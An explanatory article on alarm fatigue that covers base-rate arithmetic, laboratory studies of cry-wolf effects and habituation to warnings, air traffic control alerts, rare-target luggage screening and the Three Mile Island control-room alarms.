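# Alarm fatigue and habituation to routine warnings

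## What alarm fatigue is and why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after they have received many that needed no action. They respond later, less often or not at all, and eventually miss an alarm that mattered. It occurs wherever a machine monitors for something rare and a person has to respond, such as in hospital wards, the control rooms of power stations and refineries, prescribing software, computer security and public storm warnings.

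*Harm From Alarm Fatigue* (Pelter and Drew, 2015), a commentary for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes one such case. A 54-year-old man with diabetes and kidney failure came into hospital with chest pain. His doctors treated him for a heart attack and put him on a wireless heart monitor in an observation unit. Overnight the monitor repeatedly sounded alarms for "low voltage" and for "asystole", the absence of a heartbeat. The nurse went to him several times and found him well each time. The doctor on duty also came to look and was not concerned. The nurse and doctor then silenced all the monitor's alarms. Nobody in that unit watched the tracings from a central desk, and nobody checked on the man for about four hours. When the nurse came to take his morning readings, he was cold and had no pulse. The cause of death was unclear, though the staff thought it was probably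 an abnormal heart rhythm.

The nurse and the doctor were right that the alarms were false. The monitor was undercounting the patient's heartbeats because the electrical signal it picked up was too weak, and a true asystole would have been obvious at the bedside. They did make a mistake, but explaining it requires some terms.

### The terms

An alarm is a signal meant to make a person check something or act. Alarms in security and prescribing software are usually called "alerts". A false alarm sounds when the condition it reports is absent, as this man's asystole alarms did. A non-actionable alarm calls for no action, but it may be true. Pelter and Drew give the example of a patient with an irregular heart rhythm whose pulse averages 135 on a monitor that sounds at 130. The staff know about the rhythm and treatment is under way, but the monitor keeps sounding. Some writers use "nuisance alarm"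 for any false alarm, while a 2026 article, *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, classes nuisance and false alarms as two kinds of non-actionable alarm.

Alarm fatigue has no agreed definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave only a loose description or none. In their own definition, frequent or non-actionable alarms lead to "sensory overload, emotional strain, and a gradual desensitization or reduced responsiveness". Because this definition specifies causes, read strictly it excludes a nurse who is neither strained nor overloaded but ignores a monitor because she has good reason to distrust it. The plainer definition, a decline in response whatever its cause, includes her and focuses on what people do. Questionnaires were the most common measure in the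 studies reviewed, and only six studies observed behavior or counted alarms directly. Much of the hospital literature therefore records how nurses feel about alarms, which may not match the alarms they miss.

The base rate is the share of a device's checks in which the dangerous condition is present. The positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true.

### The threshold

A detector measures something that tends to accompany danger, such as the voltage at an electrode, the pressure in a vessel or a pattern of entries in a server's log, and it sounds when the measurement crosses a threshold. Harmless conditions sometimes produce the same readings as dangerous ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

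Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of dangers caught against the share of harmless occasions that set off the alarm. A detector that never sounds is at one end of the curve, and one that always sounds is at the other. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the second with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown, which identifies every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer. Changing the threshold only moves a device along its curve, so catching as many dangers with fewer false alarms requires a better detector. For heart monitors, Pelter and Drew suggest an algorithm that would discard an apparent asystole unless blood pressure dropped at the same moment.

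A device's place on the curve depends on who bears the consequences of each kind of error. Pelter and Drew explain that the makers of heart monitors never want to miss an important rhythm disturbance, so they set the alarms to err on the safe side. The monitors catch close to 100% of true disturbances but also give many false alarms. Nearly nine in ten of the rhythm alarms that Drew's group checked in intensive care were false. A missed cardiac arrest harms a patient and leads to an inquiry and perhaps a lawsuit, while a false alarm takes a minute of a nurse's time and costs the manufacturer nothing. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, find the same tension in teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks, where detection rules aim to miss nothing but only a limited number of analysts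 can read the alerts.

A low alarm threshold is safe only if people keep responding to the alarms. In a hypothetical example, one monitor detects 99% of emergencies but gives so many false alarms that staff answer only 60% of its alarms, while another detects 90% and staff answer 95% of its alarms. Help reaches about 59% of the patients who need it under the first monitor and about 86% under the second, but a manufacturer that tests the monitors without staff will prefer the first.

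### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks, of which 10 involve a real emergency. It catches 99% of the emergencies and sounds falsely in 5% of the other 9,990 checks. That makes about 10 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are true. Most of the alarms are false even though nothing is wrong with the detector, because harmless checks outnumber emergencies by about a thousand to one.

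In general, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of dangers that the detector catches and *f* for its false-alarm rate,

positive predictive value = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the false-alarm rate decides nearly everything, because it multiplies almost the whole population of checks. A detector that caught all ten emergencies instead of 99% of them would still be right less than 2% of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect:

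| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 checks | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | about 10 | 1.9% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |

For even half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall fiftyfold, to about 0.1%. Using the detector where the danger is more common also raises the share of true alarms. If one check in ten involved an emergency, the original device, with its 5% false-alarm rate, would give 990 true alarms and 450 false ones in 10,000 checks, so about 69% would be true. A ward therefore cannot work out how many of its alarms will be real from a specification sheet that lists only the detection and false-alarm rates.

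An alarm that is usually false is still informative. In the example, the chance of an emergency rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 51 when the alarm sounds, and falls to roughly 1 in 95,000 when it is silent.

People tend to neglect the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, illustrated it for readers in computer security with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate for the sick and the healthy alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a positive result means your chance of being ill is about 1%. He then considered a small network of a few tens of workstations, which he supposed would log a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions daily, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an attack. Even if a detector caught every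 intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions, 58% of the alarms would be real at that same rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, though that rate sounds excellent, the officer in charge would get about 100 false alarms a day and only some 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the usefulness of such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks. When he compared published results for detectors with this standard, several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

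The network was hypothetical, and Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. More recent evidence suggests he was not too pessimistic. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. His claim about people was more speculative. He expected a low share of true alarms to "teach" the officer to ignore them all, even on days with few enough alarms to investigate every one. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, so he relied on research in process plants, which suggested that operators lose trust in a device well before half its alarms are false. Burglars seem to have known about this effect for a long time. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

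### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

If 98% of alarms are false, ignoring one may be quite reasonable. It depends on the stakes. Answering pays when

chance that the alarm is true × loss that answering would avert > cost of answering.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) uses this rule as the benchmark for a laboratory game in which players either pay for safety or risk losing 100 tokens. If safety costs 25 tokens, players do best to buy it once the chance of loss reaches 25%, and if it costs 75, once the chance reaches 75%.

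In the example of the 10,000 checks, the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 in 51, so answering is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent in a real emergency is more than about 51 times the effort of answering one alarm. A nurse who spends a minute on each alarm spends less than an hour per real emergency, which is well worth it to catch a cardiac arrest. Pelter and Drew ask whether anyone would call the police about a car whose alarm goes off all the time, and a passer-by who ignores it is making a reasonable choice. Neglect becomes harmful when people stop answering alarms even though the expected harm of ignoring them is still greater than the effort of answering. A falling response rate alone doesn't show whether people are ignoring alarms they should answer.

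The rule is harder to apply in real cases. Answering an alarm is a greater burden when the nurse has to leave another patient to do it, and the person who bears that burden is often not the one who suffers the loss if a real danger is missed. The rule also depends on the chance that this particular alarm is real, given everything else the responder knows, and that chance can be far from the average.

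The mistake on the observation unit was silencing every alarm. After several visits to a man who was plainly alive, the nurse and the doctor had strong evidence that each new asystole alarm was false, so discounting those alarms was sensible. But silencing everything also removed alarms they had no reason to doubt, for a patient whose heart attack put him at risk of a fatal rhythm. Pelter and Drew think a true alarm might have saved him. They also suggest a simple alternative, moving the monitor to a lead with a stronger signal, which might have ended the false alarms without ending the monitoring. Computer security has a similar problem. Acting on every signal from an intrusion detector is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times.

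### Three explanations for the decline

Habituation, the cry-wolf effect and overload are three explanations for why people stop answering alarms. Habituation is the automatic weakening of attention to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. It requires no opinion about the alarm, and researchers study it even in plants. The cry-wolf effect is learned distrust: people respond less to a source because its earlier alarms proved false. Breznitz (1984) wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf*, calling it the "false alarm effect". Overload occurs when there are more alarms than a person can handle, even if all of them are true and the person trusts them completely.

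| | Habituation | Cry-wolf effect | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does response recover after a rest? | Yes, at least partly | No, not until the alarms prove more reliable | Only if fewer alarms arrive afterwards |
| Does a new sound or look help? | Yes, until it too becomes familiar | No, if people know the same detector is behind it | No, unless it makes alarms quicker to sort |
| Does accuracy matter, or only volume? | Mainly repetition; true alarms fade too | Accuracy, even when alarms are few | Volume, relative to the time available |

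The tests are less clear-cut in practice. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) includes recovery after a pause in its updated list of habituation's features. But *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* notes that some of the loss of response can last for days or weeks, so a nurse who is as unresponsive after a free weekend as before it may still be habituated. A change of signal is a better test. People respond more strongly to a stimulus that differs from the familiar one, and according to *Habituation as optimal filtering*, a novel stimulus can also revive the response to the old one. The number of alarms alone does not distinguish habituation from overload, because faster repetition also brings faster habituation, which *Learning in Plants* lists among habituation's basic characteristics.

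The rate at which alarms arrive helps distinguish overload from distrust. If the 10,000 checks all fall within one eight-hour shift, a lone nurse would need about eight and a half hours to answer the 509 or so alarms at a minute each, so she will miss some however much she trusts the monitor. If the checks are spread over a month, she gets about 17 alarms a day and has plenty of time to answer them, but still only one in 51 is true. Any decline in her response then suggests distrust or habituation. Axelsson's security officer, who ignores alarms he has time to investigate, is an example of distrust without overload.

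The remedies also differ, since a habituated person needs signals that vary, a distrustful one needs a better detector, and an overloaded one needs fewer alarms or more colleagues. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to find out which of these problems affected 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose software showed them reminders about recommended care. If exposure dulls response, clinicians should accept a new reminder most often in its first months. Only one of six new reminders, a flu vaccination prompt, followed that pattern, probably because some patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of reminders fell by about 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by about 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder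 for the same patient. The clinician's total number of patients and visits made no difference.

This is weak evidence against habituation. Six reminders are few, and the typical clinician was already getting more than 4,000 a year, so attention to anything that looked like a reminder may have faded before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also treat repeats as a burden on attention, but a clinician may skip a repeat because she has no time for it or because she has learned that repeats are not worth reading, and the records look the same either way. Separating distrust from overload requires an experiment that changes the share of alarms that are true while holding their number fixed.

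## Experiments on people who receive unreliable alarms

Since the 1990s, researchers have given volunteers a task that keeps them busy, sounded an alarm that is right only some of the time, and recorded how often and how quickly they respond. Some of these experiments don't isolate the effect of accuracy, because making an alarm less accurate often also changes how many alarms people hear. But in several, response clearly declined among people who had plenty of time to answer, which rules out overload as the main cause.

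### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that needed both concentration and hand control. Alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, or about half when half were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

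Response rates rose and fell with the alarms' accuracy, as the cry-wolf explanation predicts. The alarms came in three levels of urgency, each with its own color and a sound from an airliner's cockpit. In his dissertation on the same 138 students, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) reports that urgency and the difficulty of the main task also affected response rates, but only modestly.

Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike. Suppose 75% of them are true and a person answers 75%. Since she cannot tell which are which, she answers 75% of the true alarms and 75% of the false ones. With *p* for the share of alarms that are true, the share of her decisions that turn out right is

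*p* × *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*),

where the first part counts the true alarms she answers and the second the false ones she ignores. At 75% this comes to 62.5%, and answering every alarm would have made her right 75% of the time.

| Share of alarms that are true | Right decisions if she always answers | If she never answers | If she matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% |
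| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |

The table treats a missed danger and a wasted trip as equally bad, which they seldom are. But the result holds for any stakes. If answering a true alarm averts a loss *L*, answering any alarm costs *c*, and she answers a share *r* of them, her average gain per alarm is

*r* × (*p* × *L* − *c*).

The part in brackets doesn't depend on *r*. If it is positive, every alarm she answers adds to the gain, so she should answer them all, and if it is negative, she should answer none. Matching always does better than the worse of these two policies and worse than the better one. When a quarter of the alarms are true, a true one is worth 10 and each answer subtracts 1, always answering gains 1.5 per alarm and matching gains less than 0.4. With the heart monitor that is right once in 51 alarms, a nurse who matched would answer about one alarm in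 51 and reach about one emergency in 51.

Matching can make sense outside the laboratory. An occasional check lets a person find out whether the alarms have become more reliable. Alarms in real workplaces also rarely look exactly alike, so someone who answers half of them may be picking the more plausible half. Neither reason explains matching in experiments designed to exclude such clues. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* describes choices for money in which people kept matching even when the outcomes had no pattern to find. Many of the matchers rated the all-or-none strategy as better once the experimenters described it to them. Matchers also scored lower on a test that rewards people for questioning the first answer that comes to mind. Matching therefore seems to be an intuitive habit that people can override if they stop to think, which a busy operator may not do.

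Other work found that responses drop at a lower level of accuracy. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but were clearly slower at 25%, according to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). Manzey's team ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did an alarm-assisted quality-control job alongside other tasks. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarm and no more than half of the alarms were true, most left a significant number unanswered.

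In the second of these experiments, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, but doing so took time away from another task. The cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but giving participants an additional task did. This suggests that distrust of alarms is most harmful when people can't verify them or are too busy to do so, and that a hospital or control room might benefit more from showing the evidence next to the alarm than from urging staff to take alarms seriously.

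An alarm can also provide some of that evidence itself. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) tested an alarm that indicated how likely it was to be true. Participants answered fewer alarms overall, but more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones, and the benefit was most noticeable under high workload. The formula then applies separately to each kind of alarm, and a person can answer all the alarms that are likely to be true and none of the others.

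### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

An alarm gives information both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, used this to distinguish two kinds of trust. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. In a perfectly rational operator, frequent false alarms would reduce only compliance, and frequent missed events would reduce only reliance.

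Meyer's own participants, students who judged visual signals in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning indicator, were not so rational. In some conditions the indicator carried no valid information. The students partly adjusted their responses to the quality of the warnings, but they kept responding to the useless ones until the end of the experiment. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. People evidently do not automatically come to distrust a bad alarm, at least within one experiment.

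Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two kinds of trust are separate. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. Some had no help with the gauge. The others had an automated aid, a synthesized voice that sounded when it detected a failure. One version of the aid was always right. Two other versions were right in 60% of trials, and one made only false alarms while the other made only misses. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

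| Aid | True alarms in 80 trials | False alarms | Failures the aid missed | Seconds to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 (on comparable trials) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 |

People who had heard many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true one as people with a perfect aid, and longer than people with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring them. Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before responding. Even so, they wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than the group whose aid missed failures.

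False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge and attended to the joystick whenever the aid was silent. But they tracked worse during silent periods than people with the perfect aid did. Average tracking error was 243 with the aid prone to false alarms and 182 with the one prone to misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the two groups without a faulty aid. Misses did not reduce compliance, and people responded at once when the aid prone to misses sounded.

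Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their evidence is good for the gauge task, but the difference between the two faulty aids on the tracking task was not statistically significant. With about eight people in each group, only a large difference would have been. The experiment also limited the harm a miss could do. A failure stayed visible on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, and participants who knew that the aid missed failures caught about 95% of those it missed. Someone who depends on a remote smoke detector has no gauge to check, so a miss may be far worse than any number of false alarms.

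Dixon and colleagues offer two possible reasons why false alarms make people watch the gauge when the aid is silent. A false alarm is conspicuous and annoying, so people may come to regard the aid as generally bad and stop distinguishing between its errors. The group with false alarms also heard more sounds, 72 in 80 trials, and each may have pulled attention away from the joystick. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the groups did not hear the same number of alarms. Overload seems unlikely, since nobody had more than one alarm to deal with in any 30 seconds. Manzey and colleagues cite studies both for and against the idea that compliance and reliance are independent, so the safest conclusion is that false alarms reduce compliance, and often reliance too.

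### Repeated warnings on computers and phones

In these experiments people could learn whether an alarm had been right. People can habituate without this feedback, and the most direct evidence comes from computer security warnings, such as the one shown when a website's certificate is invalid. Earlier studies had measured habituation within one sitting. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites an online experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% then noticed at once that its contents had changed. Vance and colleagues wanted to know how habituation develops over days and weeks.

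Their first experiment put 15 people in a brain scanner at the same time each day for a working week. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and a camera recorded eye movements. Each day participants saw 260 images for three seconds apiece and rated the severity of any warnings among them. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same. The other half were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed, for example by gaining a warning symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing as they appeared. The researchers also included 20 images each day that participants had never seen before, to separate habituation from fatigue, which would have weakened responses to the new images as well.

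Activity in the brain's visual areas fell each time a warning reappeared, as did the number of times people's eyes came to rest on it (fixations). Fixations averaged 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. Eye tracking showed a recovery of about 0.37 fixations, roughly half of what people lost between the first and fourth showing of a warning in a single day. Brain scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no statistically significant recovery on the fifth. Despite the overnight recovery, attention would therefore decline over each week of daily exposure.

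Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the researchers' statistical model, fixations on the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across the week. The changes did not increase the overnight recovery.

People who already know what a warning says may only glance at it and still obey it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment on people's own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, students downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions told students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and a quiz checked that they knew the four. Students who installed too many such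 apps could lose their course credit. The warning's appearance stayed the same for 55 students and changed for 47.

At first, both groups refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging warning refused 55%, and those with the changing warning refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so overload cannot explain the fall. Each additional warning lowered the odds that a student would refuse a risky app by about 2.7% with the unchanging warning and about 1.2% with the changing one, a small effect that adds up over 70 warnings.

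Distrust is harder to exclude, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. The researchers reply that this was true of both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher in the group whose warnings changed appearance. That is a fair argument for about two-thirds of the decline, the part that changing the warnings prevented. It does little to explain the 11 points that the changing group also lost, which could be due to habituation, distrust or boredom with the assignment. The changing warnings were probably not just scarier, since the two groups started with about the same adherence.

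Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of a day or more, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the direction they expected. On the stricter two-sided test, the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The participants were young, paid and doing an assigned task, and more than a third of the warnings they saw were about risky apps, a far larger share than most phone users see. A fall of 32 points in three weeks is striking when risky apps were that common.

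It is doubtful that the remedy would work for other alarms. Changing the appearance of a warning suits warnings that people read, but nurses and plant operators often have to recognize an alarm by its sound from across a room, and a changing sound would make that harder.

### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

All of these participants were students or other volunteers. Air traffic controllers work with an alarm that is often wrong, the conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are on course to come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, the journal version of the main study, reports that some accounts partly blame the cry-wolf effect for midair collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in radar records in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used aircraft tracks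 to determine whether each of 497 alerts was true, whether a plane changed course in response and how soon, and whether the planes ended up closer than the rules allow.

In a study of air traffic control, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts did not respond more slowly to true alerts or leave more of them unanswered, as would be expected if they had learned to distrust the alerts. These centers also had no more cases of planes coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

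This last finding is probably the main reason for the difference from the laboratory results. A controller watches the same radar picture from which the computer derives its alert, and usually knows about a conflict already. She is like Manzey's participants who could check the data, except that checking is already her job and adds no work. An accuracy of 53% is also well above the 39% at which Getty's volunteers were still responding quickly. And a false alert about two planes that really were converging may reduce trust less than an alarm with no visible cause, because the controller can see why it sounded.

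The same finding limits what the study can prove. If controllers mostly act on what they see, their response times measure how well they watch the radar, and an alert matters only when they have missed something. Those cases are rare, but they are the ones in which a controller who had stopped believing the alerts would do harm. The comparison between centers is also correlational, and centers with more false alerts may differ in traffic or staffing in ways that hide an effect.

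Conflict alerts can be much less accurate than this. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centers were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings there that a plane was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the figures describe non-actionable alarms and aren't comparable with the 47% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false. The figures also can't be used to test for a cry-wolf effect, because an alert that controllers wrongly ignored might count as a nuisance. In West African upper airspace, experts who reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). The 2009 result can't be assumed to apply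 to a system like that one, where a controller could work for months without a true alert.

### Rare targets and planted threats

A person who answers every alarm may still miss the danger, because she has to look for it and has learned not to expect it. Psychologists study this problem with visual searches, in which people act as the detector. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for targets in mock X-ray images of luggage and varied how often a target was present. When targets were rare, people spent less time on each image and missed a larger share of the targets, a result known as the prevalence effect.

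Haste seems to cause some of the misses. Observers who can correct their last response catch some of their own mistakes, so at least some of the time they notice the target just after pressing the key for "nothing there". A searcher who has seen hundreds of empty images gets into a fast rhythm of answering "no" because "no" is nearly always right. In the terms used for alarms, her personal threshold for reporting a danger has risen. This adjustment is sensible if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, but it is dangerous if the target is a bomb.

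The effect was strong in a game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those 30 items only 27% of the time, but found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. The paper itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency added about the same number of percentage points to the detection rate. Players are not trained screeners and risk nothing by missing an item, but the game produces enough searches to study much rarer items than a laboratory could.

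Airports try to counteract the effect with threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. This makes targets more frequent and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, since a screener who misses a real weapon seldom finds out. Laboratory results from Wolfe's group offer some support for the idea. They suggest that brief retraining might help correct how security staff search, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

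The game data suggest a weakness in using planted images, though. Players seemed to adjust to the frequency of each item separately, and searched less for the ones that almost never came up. If airports mostly plant images of guns and knives, screeners may get better at finding those but not at finding an unfamiliar explosive, which would remain as rare as before. The planted images would have to cover the whole range of threats, including those nobody has yet brought to an airport. Neither Wolfe's experiment nor the game tested planted images on working screeners, so the case for the practice rests on how volunteers respond when targets become more common.

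Planting also brings back the cry-wolf effect. Suppose the software adds a weapon to one bag in 1,000 and one bag in a million contains a real one. When a screener spots a weapon, the chance that it is real is about one in 1,000, and she will learn this quickly. The system depends on requiring her to report the weapon before the software reveals whether it was a test. If she could find out first, she would have good reason to assume that every weapon on her screen was a test.

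## Three Mile Island, 1979: more than 100 alarms in the first minutes

On the morning of March 28, 1979, the operators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, faced more than 100 alarms within minutes. The volunteers in the gauge experiment never had to deal with several alarms at once. A valve had stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor through it for more than two hours before anyone closed off the leak. Several official inquiries reconstructed the accident in enough detail to examine how much the alarms contributed to it.

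### How the accident unfolded

In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the hot core to steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. High pressure keeps the water in the reactor loop from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which normally holds water with steam above it, controls that pressure. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay at first still produces about 6% as much heat as before the shutdown, so the core has to stay covered with water.

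At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically (a turbine trip). Pressure in the reactor loop rose, and within seconds a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds into the accident. Up to this point the plant was responding as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, at about 13 seconds, but it stuck open.

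A red light on the control panel went out when the electrical signal to open the valve stopped. The light did not show whether the valve had closed, but the operators assumed that it had. Two minutes in, low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let it fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. About two and a half minutes later, they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

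Soon afterwards the water in the loop began to boil. Steam displaced water from the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level there stayed high while the reactor was losing water. In the first 100 minutes the loop lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off to protect them. The top of the core was then uncovered. About two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, someone closed a backup valve below the stuck one, and the pressure began to recover. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, although almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

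### The alarm system

The control room had more than 750 annunciators, small labeled windows that light up when a measurement crosses a limit. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues at the Essex Corporation, a human-factors firm, studied them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The team built a full-scale model of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew who were on duty during the accident walk through their actions in its first 150 minutes. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), the team judged the annunciators to have been "of no real use" to the operators during that time.

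The alarm system could not suppress unimportant alarms or pick out the important ones. The alarm windows were not arranged by priority or grouped by function, and the sounds did not indicate an alarm's urgency or location. To learn what had changed, operators had to find and read the windows. If that took three seconds per window, 100 windows would take five minutes, longer than the operators had before they cut back the cooling water. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away: "It wasn't giving us any useful information."

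Most of these alarms were probably accurate. The turbine and pumps had stopped, and pressures and levels were outside their normal ranges. This differs from the problem of rare dangers, where most alarms are false. In a plant with many connected machines, a single failure sets off alarms on all the machines it affects. Each alarm can be accurate but give the operators little new information.

The operators also could not see some of the instruments they needed. One emergency procedure listed the pressure and temperature of the drain tank, into which the relief valve discharged, as main signs that the valve had failed. The gauges for these were on a panel outside the main operating area, and operators who were controlling the plant by hand could not easily leave their stations. About 15 minutes into the accident, the rising pressure burst a safety disc on the tank. The panel kept no chart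 of past readings, so anyone who looked later would probably have seen low pressure and no sign that it had been high.

A printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, according to the President's Commission, so the operators couldn't use it to follow the order of events. The earliest alarms in a chain of failures are usually closest to the cause, but the lit windows on a panel don't show which came first. A printout that late is nearly useless to someone deciding what to do in the next five minutes, though it can help investigators afterward.

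The control room had 750 alarm windows, but none for a reactor shutdown. Nothing showed directly that the coolant had begun to boil, so operators had to work it out by comparing temperature and pressure with a curve in their procedures. Someone had also left valves closed on the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and there was no alarm for this. It took eight minutes for an operator to find the closed valves. A maintenance tag was covering one of the two lights that showed their position. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it took up the operators' attention when they had other things to work out.

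Other designers had done better with the technology of the time. Malone and colleagues compared the room with those of two plants from the same period, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Oconee in South Carolina:

| | Three Mile Island 2 | Calvert Cliffs 1 | Oconee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays hidden from a short operator by the front panel | 503 | 0 | 2 |
| Upright meters above a short operator's eye level | 115 | 75 | 1 |
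| A new alarm's appearance | Flashing white on white | Bright white on dull orange | Flashing white on white |

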